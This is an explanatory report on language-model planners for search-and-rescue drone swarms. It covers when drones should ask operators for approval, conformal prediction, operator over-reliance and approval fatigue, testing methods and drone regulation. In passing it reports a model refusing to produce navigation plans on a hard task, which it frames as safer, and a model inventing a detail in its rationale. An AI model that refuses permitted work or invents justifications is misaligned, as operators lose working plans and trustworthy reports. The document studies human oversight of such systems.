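Cai and colleagues ran everything on the drone because their radio carried only about 100 kilobits a second, so a single small image took eight seconds to send. Cloud models then took another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average, and occasionally more than 4.7. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel roughly 100 metres while waiting for an answer. The same radio could send a 1,000-character text description in less than a tenth of a second, so a drone that writes its own captions could still use a cloud model.

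The model had to be very small to run on board. The robot's computer, a Jetson Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory, weighs about 180 grams and draws 25 watts. A smaller board with 8 gigabytes could not hold all the software at once. On the Orin NX, a separate captioner and a small text model answered in 0.8 seconds, while four compact vision-language models took between 2.8 and 7.6 seconds. The captioner setup is faster, but its text model cannot use any visual detail that the caption leaves out.

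The model comparison by Ortiz and colleagues is weaker evidence about the effects of where a model runs than it might seem. They used GPT-5-nano to represent a model small enough for a drone, but ran it in the cloud. Only InternVL 2.5 ran on a nearby computer, and the team did not test it in complete landings. It responded in 8.6 seconds, faster than the three GPT-5 models but slower than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

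For real flights, Cleland-Huang and colleagues planned to run CAIRN's local planner on the drone, and its language model and swarm-wide planner at the ground station. A mesh radio, in which drones can relay messages for each other, would connect the two. GPT-4o, which they used in simulation, is available only over the internet, so in a remote valley the ground station would need a satellite connection or a model that runs locally.

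With this division, a drone that loses its link behind a ridge can still navigate and search, but it cannot get an interpretation of a new clue. Its safety envelope must run on board so that the limits still apply. If no answer arrives within a set time, the drone can save the clue's image and position, continue its assigned search, and send both once the link returns. If it reaches its battery limit before then, it should go home.

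A model's recommendation may be out of date by the time it arrives. Inspecting a red jacket may be sensible when the drone is 200 metres away with 20 minutes of battery, but five minutes later the drone may be across the valley, and another drone may already have checked the jacket. Each recommendation should therefore include an expiry time and the time of the image it was based on, and the drone should repeat its battery and airspace checks before acting on it.

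## Deciding when a person must approve

A recommendation that passes every automatic check may still need a person's approval, for instance because it would pull several drones away from the most likely area. But the drone may have to wait for an answer, and an operator who receives too many requests may stop reading them. Designers therefore need rules for which decisions to refer to a person.

### Leaving the main strategy

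CAIRN's first rule uses entropy, this time for the system's belief in its five search strategies. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give two examples.

| Strategy | Example with a dominant strategy | Example without one |
|---|---|---|
| Region Search | 65% | 23% |
| Waterways Search | 12% | 22% |
| Trail Search | 10% | 22% |
| Shelter Search | 8% | 21% |
| Contour Search | 5% | 12% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.69 | 0.99 |

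When one strategy dominates, a drone may act on a clue within that strategy or switch to that strategy from another. It needs approval to leave the dominant strategy or to move between two minor ones. When no strategy dominates, the drone may switch without approval among strategies whose probabilities are close to the highest, but it must notify the operator. In the second example, only a switch to Contour Search would need approval. When the drone only has to notify the operator, the human is "on the loop": the robot acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in.

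The rule worked well in a simulated search for a lost girl. Seven drones were following Region Search when one found a red hat at the edge of a lake. The hat raised the system's belief in Waterways Search, but not enough to change the strategy automatically, so the software alerted the operator, who confirmed the change. One drone went to the lakeshore, three began to search the lake, and a drone soon found the girl. The rule brought in a person for the mission's most important decision, but if the operator had been busy, the drones would have kept searching the region while the girl was at the lake.

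### More freedom when the system knows less

The argument for letting drones switch strategies alone when the system is least certain is that a mistaken switch then loses little. Moving from Region Search to Waterways Search lowers the estimated probability by 53 percentage points in the first example and by only one in the second. Asking the operator about every near-tie would also take up a lot of their time.

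On the other hand, a person's knowledge could help most in a near-tie. If the girl's father mentions that she loves water, that might settle the question. Notifying the operator gives them a chance to use this information, but only if they read the notification in time.

Whether a person must approve an action should also depend on how easily the drones can undo it. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control computers and robots, points out that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if it is reversible, but that the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if the action is irreversible. Redirecting one drone for five minutes is almost reversible, but sending the whole swarm over a ridge an hour before dark is much harder to undo and should need approval even if the strategies are nearly tied.

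Entropy also doesn't reliably show whether one strategy dominates. Suppose two strategies have 45% each and the other three share the remaining 10%. The normalised entropy is about 0.66, lower than in the first example, so a rule that used only entropy would treat a tie as a strong consensus. A simpler rule would let a drone switch to any strategy within, say, five percentage points of the leader. This gives the same permissions as CAIRN's rule in both published examples and also handles the tie correctly.

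### The price of a detour

CAIRN's second rule weighs the expected benefit of an action against its downsides. A closer look at the blurred object in a tree that might be the girl's red hat would take about two minutes, so the drone goes without asking. If the downsides outweighed the expected benefit, the drone would queue the image and position, and a person or the swarm's planning software could later assign the task to any available drone.

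A detour saves time on average if:

probability that the clue is real × minutes saved > minutes spent

With a 10% chance that the red object is the hat, a two-minute detour is worthwhile if finding the hat would save more than 20 minutes. For a ten-minute detour, the estimate in the simulated mission, finding the hat would have to save more than 100 minutes. The 10% would itself come partly from the language model's judgement, so if the model overestimates that chance, it will also overestimate the value of the detour.

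Judging each detour separately can also use up the time set aside for investigating sightings. If a 40-minute flight allows six minutes for this, three two-minute detours could each seem minor but together take all of it. The software should deduct each detour from the allowance and become more selective as less time remains.

### Advisers for safety, ethics and regulation

Under the third rule, three AI advisers review the plan. The Safety Controller draws on standards for hazards and software, such as the US military's MIL-STD-882E. The Ethical Governor uses humanitarian codes and data-protection principles, and the Regulatory Auditor uses US rules for small drones, including limits on altitude and night flights. If the advisers cannot agree, the plan goes to a person along with the advisers' concerns.

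Cleland-Huang and colleagues imagine a drone that would have to cross protected airspace to investigate signs of a capsized boat. The Regulatory Auditor might flag the violation, the Ethical Governor might classify it as justified because lives could be at stake, and the Safety Controller might assess hazards along the route. It is sensible to refer this case to an operator, who can understand the conflict quickly by seeing the three assessments.

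But the advisers are language models too, and they may make the same wrong assumption about the clue or the map even though they read different documents. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence and shouldn't be enough to open a no-fly area. If they disagree, that is a good reason to involve a person.

### Using past cases to decide when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases, instead of the designers' judgement, to set the threshold for asking a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots with language-model planners in a system called KnowNo.

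The language model first writes four possible next actions. Software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability. Before using the robot, the team collects a calibration set of example cases for which people have marked the correct action. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases. The team chooses a threshold based on how low a probability the model sometimes gives to the correct action in these cases. In a new case, every option at or above the threshold goes into the prediction set. The robot acts if the set contains exactly one option, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

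To calculate the threshold, software gives each of the n calibration cases a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the correct action. If the team accepts an error rate of ε, the software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

threshold = 1 − (the score in position k)

In an invented example, a search team has only nine calibration cases. The model's probabilities for the correct action in these cases were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. For an error rate of 20%, k is 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. The drone then finds two clues.

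| Possible action | Backpack at the trailhead | Cap in a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Search the trail | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Search the stream | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Take a closer look | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Continue the current search | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Something else | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Two options for the backpack reach 0.30, so the drone asks a person. Only one option for the cap does, so the drone searches the stream by itself. If the team accepted an error rate of only 10%, the threshold would fall to 0.10 and the drone would ask about the cap as well. For an error rate of 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the team would need at least 19 cases to guarantee that rate.

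The method guarantees that, on average, the prediction set contains the correct action at least as often as the team specified, if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. This holds even for a poor model, because the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Plans were still correct in 87% of cases, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

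The guarantee limits the error rate across all cases, not the rate among cases in which the robot acts alone. Suppose a drone with a permitted error rate of 20% handles 100 clues and acts alone on 50. All 20 permitted errors could fall among those 50, so 40% of its unsupervised actions could be wrong.

KnowNo also asked for help very often. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, it asked for help in 92% of trials. Its plans were correct in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. KnowNo was tested with 2023 language models on deliberately ambiguous tasks, so newer systems should need less help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to train language models to produce smaller prediction sets, which reduced requests for help.

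Asking the user doesn't solve every problem. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot asks the user when an instruction is ambiguous, but requests retraining when it lacks the ability to do the task. An operator can tell a drone whether a backpack belongs to the hiker, but no answer will fix a detector that cannot recognise anything under trees.

### Places unlike the calibration data

The guarantee weakens when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose the nine cases above came from open meadows and the next search is in a burned forest, where the model often mistakes stumps for people and equipment. If the model gives the correct action a probability below 0.30 in four out of nine cases, the prediction set will contain the correct action only 56% of the time, but the software will still use the threshold chosen for 80% coverage. The drone might not ask a person more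 often, because the model can give a wrong action such a high probability that it is the only one in the set.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, aiming for prediction sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. They varied only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and how much they compressed the model's numbers to save memory. In one test, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings didn't match, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. Some other mismatches had little effect or made the sets larger than necessary.

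Engineers may calibrate a model on a large computer and then compress it to fit on a drone, so they should repeat the calibration with the exact version that will fly. For models whose settings could change during use, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each version separately and using the most cautious threshold, which would lead to more requests for help.

Changes in the surroundings are harder to handle. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The weighting improved coverage on a general-knowledge test, but it can't help much in a burned forest if none of the stored cases resemble one. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, instead measures a relevant condition, such as traffic density, and generates artificial calibration data for it. A search team could try this with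 tree cover or light if it had a realistic enough simulator.

A search also involves a series of related decisions, which makes the method's main assumption less plausible, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). The paper recommends calibrating different kinds of decision separately because their mistakes have different consequences. Clues from one flight share the same light, terrain and missing person, so 400 clues from ten missions provide much less information than 400 clues from 400 missions. Few teams will have data from that many missions, so a search team should treat the stated success rate as a target. It could also have the drone refer the decision to a person whenever a scene looks unlike the calibration images, using an anomaly score like Sinha and colleagues'.

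### When the person accepts a wrong answer

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always chooses correctly when the right option is in the set. Studies of people advised by AI show that this is often untrue.

The closest evidence for drones comes from Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They asked 57 people to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. All the participants had experience with AI, but the paper does not describe them as drone operators. The detection system was right about 14 of the alerts and wrong about six. A third of the participants saw only its verdict, a third could also consult a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a language model that had the same information.

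| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy overall, but they also made people much more likely to abandon a correct judgement. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, almost the same as the participants who used the language model, so on average the participants' review added very little to the system's accuracy.

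Participants' trust ratings did not reveal the over-reliance. They averaged 4.20 out of 5 with the dashboard and 4.23 with the language model, although participants using the language model kept far fewer of their correct judgements. The study recorded each participant's decision before showing any explanation, so asking an operator for a first opinion may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

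Experienced professionals are less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but many still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. A drone operator could develop the same trust after a series of correct recommendations.

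Training may help people judge when to trust AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target-identification task, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance than members of the general public of similar age and education. Cadets receive training in AI and high-stakes decisions, but the academy also selects them, so the difference may not be due to training.

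People can also trust a system too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. An approval step should therefore help operators tell good advice from bad, not just make them more suspicious.

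### Too many requests

Even a careful operator may become less attentive after dozens of approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The AI company had observed it among users of Claude Code, a programming assistant that asked for permission before running commands.

Anthropic then tested how well people review such requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that includes this check, and the testers worked in a practice environment, where they may have been less careful than with their own files. Even so, the decline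 during a session suggests that people may review requests less carefully when a system asks often.

In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference still gives some support to asking a drone operator to approve a whole plan to search the lake rather than each turn and photograph.

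Suppose each of seven drones finds a possible clue every five minutes and each clue leads to a plan. If the system refers 43% of plans to a person, as the cognition envelope did for nearby clues in staged tests, the operator would receive about 36 approval requests an hour. If each took 30 seconds to answer, the operator would spend about 18 minutes of every hour on them, leaving less time to supervise the drones.

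There is little direct evidence on how language models affect operators' workload in emergency drone operations. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) had seven people monitor a simulated drone mission for about five minutes, with and without an AI assistant. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the assistant, and rated their trust in it highly. Five minutes is too short to measure fatigue, and trust ratings did not show who was relying too much on the system in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

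### What a person can add

A yes-or-no question doesn't let operators use everything they know. *Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, examined how 226 master's students in engineering prompted a language model to guide a robot around obstacles on a simulated grid. The students could not revise a prompt after submitting it.

On the simplest task, visiting three points in any order, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced a plan with a collision for 61.0% of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, did so for 31.7%. Its success rate fell from 51.5% on this task to 33.7% when the robot had to visit the points in order without crossing its own path, and to 22.0% when Dicke added a fourth point.

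On the hardest task, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to produce a plan for 15.9% of prompts. Refusing is safer than hitting an obstacle, but for about 62% of prompts the model produced a plan that missed a goal or broke a rule. A system that asked a person for help only when the model refused would have missed most of the failures.

Detailed human guidance helped most on the hardest task. Prompts that specified at least three positions along the route succeeded about 35% of the time, compared with about 15% for prompts that gave only the goal. Students chose how much detail to give, so some of the difference may come from more careful students rather than better prompts. The models are also old, and the study did not test whether students would notice a bad plan. But the results suggest that an operator should be able to correct a plan, for example by drawing a route along the stream, and not just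 accept or reject it.

### What the approval request should show

*Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions with eight police officers from five Virginia agencies about how they search for missing people and how ground robots could help. The robots were hypothetical, and the researchers took notes instead of recording the 90-minute sessions. The officers said they had too few staff and constantly had to revise their plans as reports came in.

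Based on these discussions, Zhou and colleagues recommend presenting AI findings as leads rather than conclusions. When the software proposes a change of plan, it should show what is different, the evidence behind it and what remains uncertain. Officers should be able to dismiss alerts easily and adjust the system's sensitivity. The study did not test whether these features improve decisions, but they address problems the officers already face.

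The officers also said that witnesses often confuse colours, such as purple and red. A request to inspect a red object should therefore indicate whether the colour of the missing girl's hat comes from a photograph or only from someone's description.

An approval request for the red object in the tree might contain the following, again with invented figures.

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
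| Image | A close crop and the full frame, with the time the drone took them |
| Location | The tree on a map, 600 metres from the girl's last known point |
| Evidence for | The object is red and about the size of a child's hat |
| Evidence against | The object is blurred and half hidden, and only a verbal description says that the hat is red |
| Cost | Ten of the drone's remaining 18 minutes, which would delay the search of the stream |
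| Choices | Inspect, ignore, send another drone, or change the plan |
| If nobody answers within a minute | The drone continues its current search and saves the image and position for later |

Each piece of evidence should link to its source, such as the image, the map or the briefing. An operator could then spot an invented detail, such as the dirt path in the rationale for the broken glasses, because it would have no linked source. Some of the evidence against a plan should also come from outside the language model, for example from the lost-person map, because a model that has misjudged a clue may not generate the best objections.

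The order of the information may matter too. Nguyen and colleagues suggested features that make people stop and think before they accept advice, but did not test any. The screen could show the image and the girl's description first and reveal the recommendation only after the operator has judged the object. Since participants in their study often abandoned a correct first judgement, the screen could also prompt operators who change their minds to name the evidence that persuaded them. These steps would take extra time, so they make most sense for expensive or irreversible decisions.

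When the operator doesn't answer a request for approval, the drone's default action should depend on which mistake would do more harm. If the drone has proposed a ten-minute detour to a red object, it should continue its search. If it may have found the girl, it should stay with her. If the language model concludes that the search is over, the drone should never return early without the operator's explicit approval.

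## Testing the system before it is used in the field

A team needs to know how often the system is wrong to set rules for when it should ask a person, so the team has to measure error rates before relying on the system in a real search. The tests of the Clue Analysis Pipeline are a useful example because most of them change one condition at a time, but there are too few of them to prove much.

### Ten searches in seven versions

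For the study by Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, three team members who had not worked on the pipeline wrote ten search scenarios. They started from accounts of five real searches, in Illinois, Washington, Colorado, Arkansas and California, and wrote two scenarios for each region. One followed the real search, with invented details where the public record had few, and the other was hypothetical. Each scenario has seven versions.

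| Version | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; the clue fits the missing person and lies within plausible reach | Whether the system recognises a clear clue |
| Degraded clue | The same clue is blurred, partly hidden or damaged | Perception under poor conditions |
| Irrelevant clue | An unrelated object replaces the clue, such as an old boot in the search for a three-year-old | False alarms |
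| Changed drones | The drones or other mission details differ | Whether the plan suits the available aircraft |
| Changed weather | The surroundings differ, which often alters how the clue looks | Perception and planning |
| Distant clue (two versions) | The clue lies far from the last known point | Whether the outside check catches implausible plans |

The team ran every version with elapsed times of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 minutes, for a total of 350 tests. The same location could therefore be implausible at one elapsed time and reasonable at another. Each test covered a single decision because a realistic simulated mission takes from 15 minutes to over an hour, and 350 missions would take at least 87.5 hours.

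Some clues required judgement. In Arkansas, the missing 16-year-old wore an orange-brown woolly hat, and the drone found a "brownish knit hat" on gravel. The set leaves out footprints and crushed grass, which human searchers also use.

### What sixty judgements support

The pipeline's relevance judgements came out as follows.

| | Judged relevant | Judged irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant clue | 47 | 3 |
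| Irrelevant clue | 0 | 10 |

These add up to 60, although ten scenarios with seven versions each should give 70. The total would be 60 if the team left out one relevant version of each scenario, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The three misses came from two scenarios, one in which a bird blocked the view and one with campfire smoke. The smoke was the baseline clue in the Colorado scenario, so the model apparently recognised it in most versions and missed it in one or two. Running each version several times would help show whether the picture or chance caused the different results.

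The pipeline caught 94% of the relevant clues in 50 cases, but versions of the same scenario are not independent. Moving the clue or changing the drones does not change the relevance checker's input, so if those versions reuse the baseline picture, they mostly repeat the same test. Counting scenarios is therefore safer than treating all 50 cases as independent, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 99%. Eight of the ten scenarios had no misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true share of scenarios without misses.

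The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence still, because there were only ten chances for one. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of ten correct rejections in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Ten irrelevant objects are too few to establish Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues' conclusion that outside checks add little at this stage. A system that wrongly accepted one such object in four could still have passed this test by luck. That calculation also assumes that the ten objects resemble the litter a drone would meet, but some, like the old boot, were easy to dismiss.

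### When nearly everything is litter

In these tests, five out of six clues were relevant. On a real flight, almost everything the detector reports will have nothing to do with the missing person, and this changes what an alert means. If b is the share of detections that are real clues, s the share of real clues the system catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

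Suppose one detection in 500 is a real clue and the system catches 94% of real clues.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per 500 detections | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 65% |
| 1% | 5 | 16% |
| 5% | 25 | 3.6% |
| 26% | 130 | 0.7% |

At two minutes per detour, five false alerts would take ten minutes, more than the six-minute allowance on a 40-minute flight. At the 26% rate, false alerts would take more than four hours. This problem doesn't show in overall accuracy. The pipeline was 95% accurate, but a program that dismissed every object would be 99.8% accurate on these 500 detections without finding anyone.

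A team would need to test about 300 irrelevant objects without a single error to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. For half of all alerts to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.19%, and showing that would take roughly 1,600 objects without an error. The team can easily collect such objects by flying a drone over popular trails on days when nobody is missing, then pair each detection with the description of an invented missing person. The set should include difficult cases, such as another child's red mitten.

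### Faults outside the language model

A correct judgement about a clue is of little use if the drone then does not respond to its pilot's commands. Fuzz testing looks for such faults by automatically running software under thousands of varied conditions. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to DroneResponse, the platform on which the Notre Dame researchers plan to run CAIRN.

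Two layers of software have to work together on these drones. The mission software tracks the current task, such as flying to a waypoint, while the flight controller has its own modes for automatic flight, landing and manual control. A pilot can change the mode at any time from a handheld controller. The tests changed modes at different moments in a flight and with different delays, and some added wind, GPS noise or compass interference.

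The team ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, and 77 failed. Software grouped the failures into 11 apparent faults. Three were mistakes in the rules for recognising a failure, and the other eight were real. The platform's developers had found only one of the eight in 18 months of normal work, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

In one of the faults, the drone ignored a pilot's request to take control during take-off. The request failed every time if it came within the first second, in 65% of runs if it came between one and five seconds, and never after that. The flight controller accepted the request reliably only after it had switched to its automatic mode. A person supervising the drone might not know that they cannot rely on being able to take control in those first five seconds.

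Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one test, the drone switched rapidly between automatic flight and landing, and the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. The other two faults involved geofences, the virtual boundaries that keep a drone inside or outside an area. The real geofence behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected. A team should test the safety envelope, which includes geofences, outdoors as well as in simulation.

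These tests did not include a language model. Adding one creates another source of commands, which the same method could test. For example, the drone should ignore a recommendation to search a lake if it arrives just after the pilot takes control, or while the drone is flying home on a low battery.

### From simulation to a real search

Simulation is the cheapest way to test a whole mission. Cleland-Huang and colleagues built a simplified simulator for CAIRN that leaves out take-off and collision avoidance and runs at least 50 times faster than their detailed one. Their tests used seven missing-person profiles, 20 clues and three locations, and each search included two to five relevant clues and two to five irrelevant ones. They report that the system behaved as expected but give no success rate. They also placed the relevant clues along routes the missing person might reasonably have taken,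 which favours a system built on the same assumptions about lost people. A harder test would include hundreds of scattered ordinary objects and some simulated people who behave unusually.

When a language model scores the tests, people should also review a sample of its verdicts. In ESARBench, for example, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to decide whether a reported clue matches the true one.

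In a **replay** test, the team gives the system images and reports from a real past search in the order that searchers received them, then compares its recommendations with what happened. The 2,600 photographs from Monviso would make a demanding test, because the system would have to pick out one helmet without raising hundreds of false alarms. Old images cover only the places where people chose to fly, so they cannot show what a drone would have found elsewhere. News reports about a search may also be in the model's training data, which would let it give the right answer from memory. The team can avoid this problem by using searches that took place after the model's training.

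In **shadow running**, the system processes data from a live search, but nobody acts on its recommendations. The team logs every input, recommendation and check, then compares them with the searchers' decisions and the outcome of the search. This measures false alarms at the real ratio of clues to litter. Measuring missed clues takes much longer. If one detection in 500 is a real clue, a team would need about 25,000 detections to see 50 real clues. The searchers should not see the recommendations, because that could influence the decisions used for comparison. However, someone outside the search team should watch the output and pass on any possible sighting of the missing person.

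Field trials expose a system to wind, weak radio links and tired operators. A large exercise in Florida and Missouri in May 2026 showed that such trials can test some parts of a system much better than others. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how drone teams collected images for CLARKE, a classifier that labels damage to buildings and roads. CLARKE is not a language model, and responders had already used it after two hurricanes in 2024.

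The drones photographed areas where no disaster had occurred, so almost everything was intact. About 5% of the road length was damaged, but CLARKE labelled 35.3% as damaged, and on one map it labelled nearly 80% as totally damaged. It misread shadows and dark tar, and it often examined the ground beside a road because the road map did not line up with the images. Its training data contained no map entirely free of damage. Responders usually fly where they expect damage, so their flights are less likely to reveal such false alarms.

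Manzini and colleagues consider the building classifier mature, partly because it scored 0.834 out of 1. But a program that labelled every building as undamaged would have scored about 0.90 by the same measure, because only 31 of the 320 buildings were damaged. The researchers conclude that exercises test the workflow well but the model's judgement poorly. The workflow test showed that CLARKE took three and a half minutes on average to analyse a map, but uploading the images took about an hour, even with the wireless network intact.

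A trial can test judgement better if the organisers know the right answers and the team does not. The DARPA Triage Challenge, a US military research competition that ended in November 2026, came close to this. Herschbach (2026), in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*, reports that drones and robot dogs had to find and assess casualties in staged disasters with actors, manikins and trained medics. For a search trial, someone outside the team could hide relevant clues and decoys, and keep the list of them sealed until the flights were over.

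CAIRN does not seem to have reached this stage. Cleland-Huang and colleagues aimed for full deployment on physical drones by fall 2025. In April 2026, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues still described putting their complete system on physical drones as future work, and no field trial of either system appears to have been published by early December. The published results therefore come from simulations and staged decisions.

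Other groups have flown related systems, but under much easier conditions. *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* includes a flight in which a tiny drone searched for a computer mouse and found it near a monitor. The researchers had mapped the 8 by 10 metre arena beforehand, and a motion-capture system tracked the drone's position. The flight shows that the software can guide a real aircraft, but a search team on a mountain would have no motion-capture system and probably a less accurate map.

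### Testing again after a change

A new language model, a reworded prompt, another detector or an extra entry in the knowledge base can change the system's answers. After every change, the team should therefore run the same full set of cases and compare the answers case by case, because two versions can both get 57 out of 60 cases right but fail on different ones.

A set of 50 relevant clues can reveal only large changes in performance. A drop from 94% to 90% would mean about two more misses, which could easily happen by chance. Once engineers fix a known failure, the test that exposed it also can't show whether the fix works in other situations. If they add guidance about campfire smoke, for example, the Colorado scenario can confirm that the guidance works there, but they would need new pictures of smoke to test whether it works in general.

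Models hosted by another company are a particular problem because the company may update or withdraw them. A team should keep to one exact version where the supplier allows it and repeat at least a short test before each deployment. If the results have changed, the system can go back to shadow running until someone finds out why.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

In the US, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most civilians who fly small drones for work. According to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*, it requires a certified remote pilot, who is responsible for compliance and must generally keep the drone in sight and below a set altitude. Flying a drone out of sight requires an individual waiver. A pilot also needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time, which would affect a seven-drone search like the one in CAIRN's simulation. Public agencies such as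 fire departments can instead fly under separate federal authorisations.

A proposed rule, Part 108, would make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine. It would shift responsibility from the pilot to the organisation, which would have to manage safety, maintenance and oversight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December, with a deadline of 7 December. Until the rule takes effect, search teams need waivers or other authorisation for these flights.

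The Federal Aviation Administration has drawn on its BEYOND test programme for the proposed rule. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports more than 48,000 flights beyond visual line of sight in the first phase and says the second will include public-safety missions. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects that the rule could transform emergency response if regulators get the safety architecture right. But Part 107 and the proposed rule mainly cover safe flying, and neither sets a test for whether a drone had a good reason to search a particular lake.

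The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them, which may cover a reasoning layer that sends out search drones. Providers must manage risks, keep logs and state how accurate the system is. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates now in force may be different. The Act exempts research before a product goes on the market but not testing in real-world conditions, so it could apply to field trials.

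Of these rules, the AI Act comes closest to covering errors of interpretation, because wrongly dismissing a child's mitten is a failure of accuracy, but it sets no maximum error rate and does not explain how to test judgements of relevance.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including those from behaviour that changes through learning, and to keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space. A robot that stays within its permitted space could still misjudge what it sees there. The regulation excludes aircraft, so it matters more for a construction robot than for a search drone.

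UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that focuses on self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case but largely lets developers choose the tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. One for a car would have to consider pictures of stop signs, because mistaking a picture for a real sign could cause a crash. The standard is much less helpful for a drone that flies safely to the wrong lake. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues list UL 4600 among the standards that support safety envelopes, but found no comparable guidance for cognition envelopes. Han and colleagues include benchmarking and accountability among the open problems for language models in drone dispatch.

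A search team can still use the format. For example, it could claim that fewer than 1% of irrelevant objects lead to a flight, and support the claim with 300 error-free tests and a list of the places and seasons they covered. The team may also have a legal reason to do this. Manzini and colleagues warn that supplying AI damage assessments without human oversight may amount to negligent misrepresentation, because emergency managers form expectations about accuracy that the developers have not corrected. The same argument could apply to a system that marks a valley as unlikely to contain the missing person.
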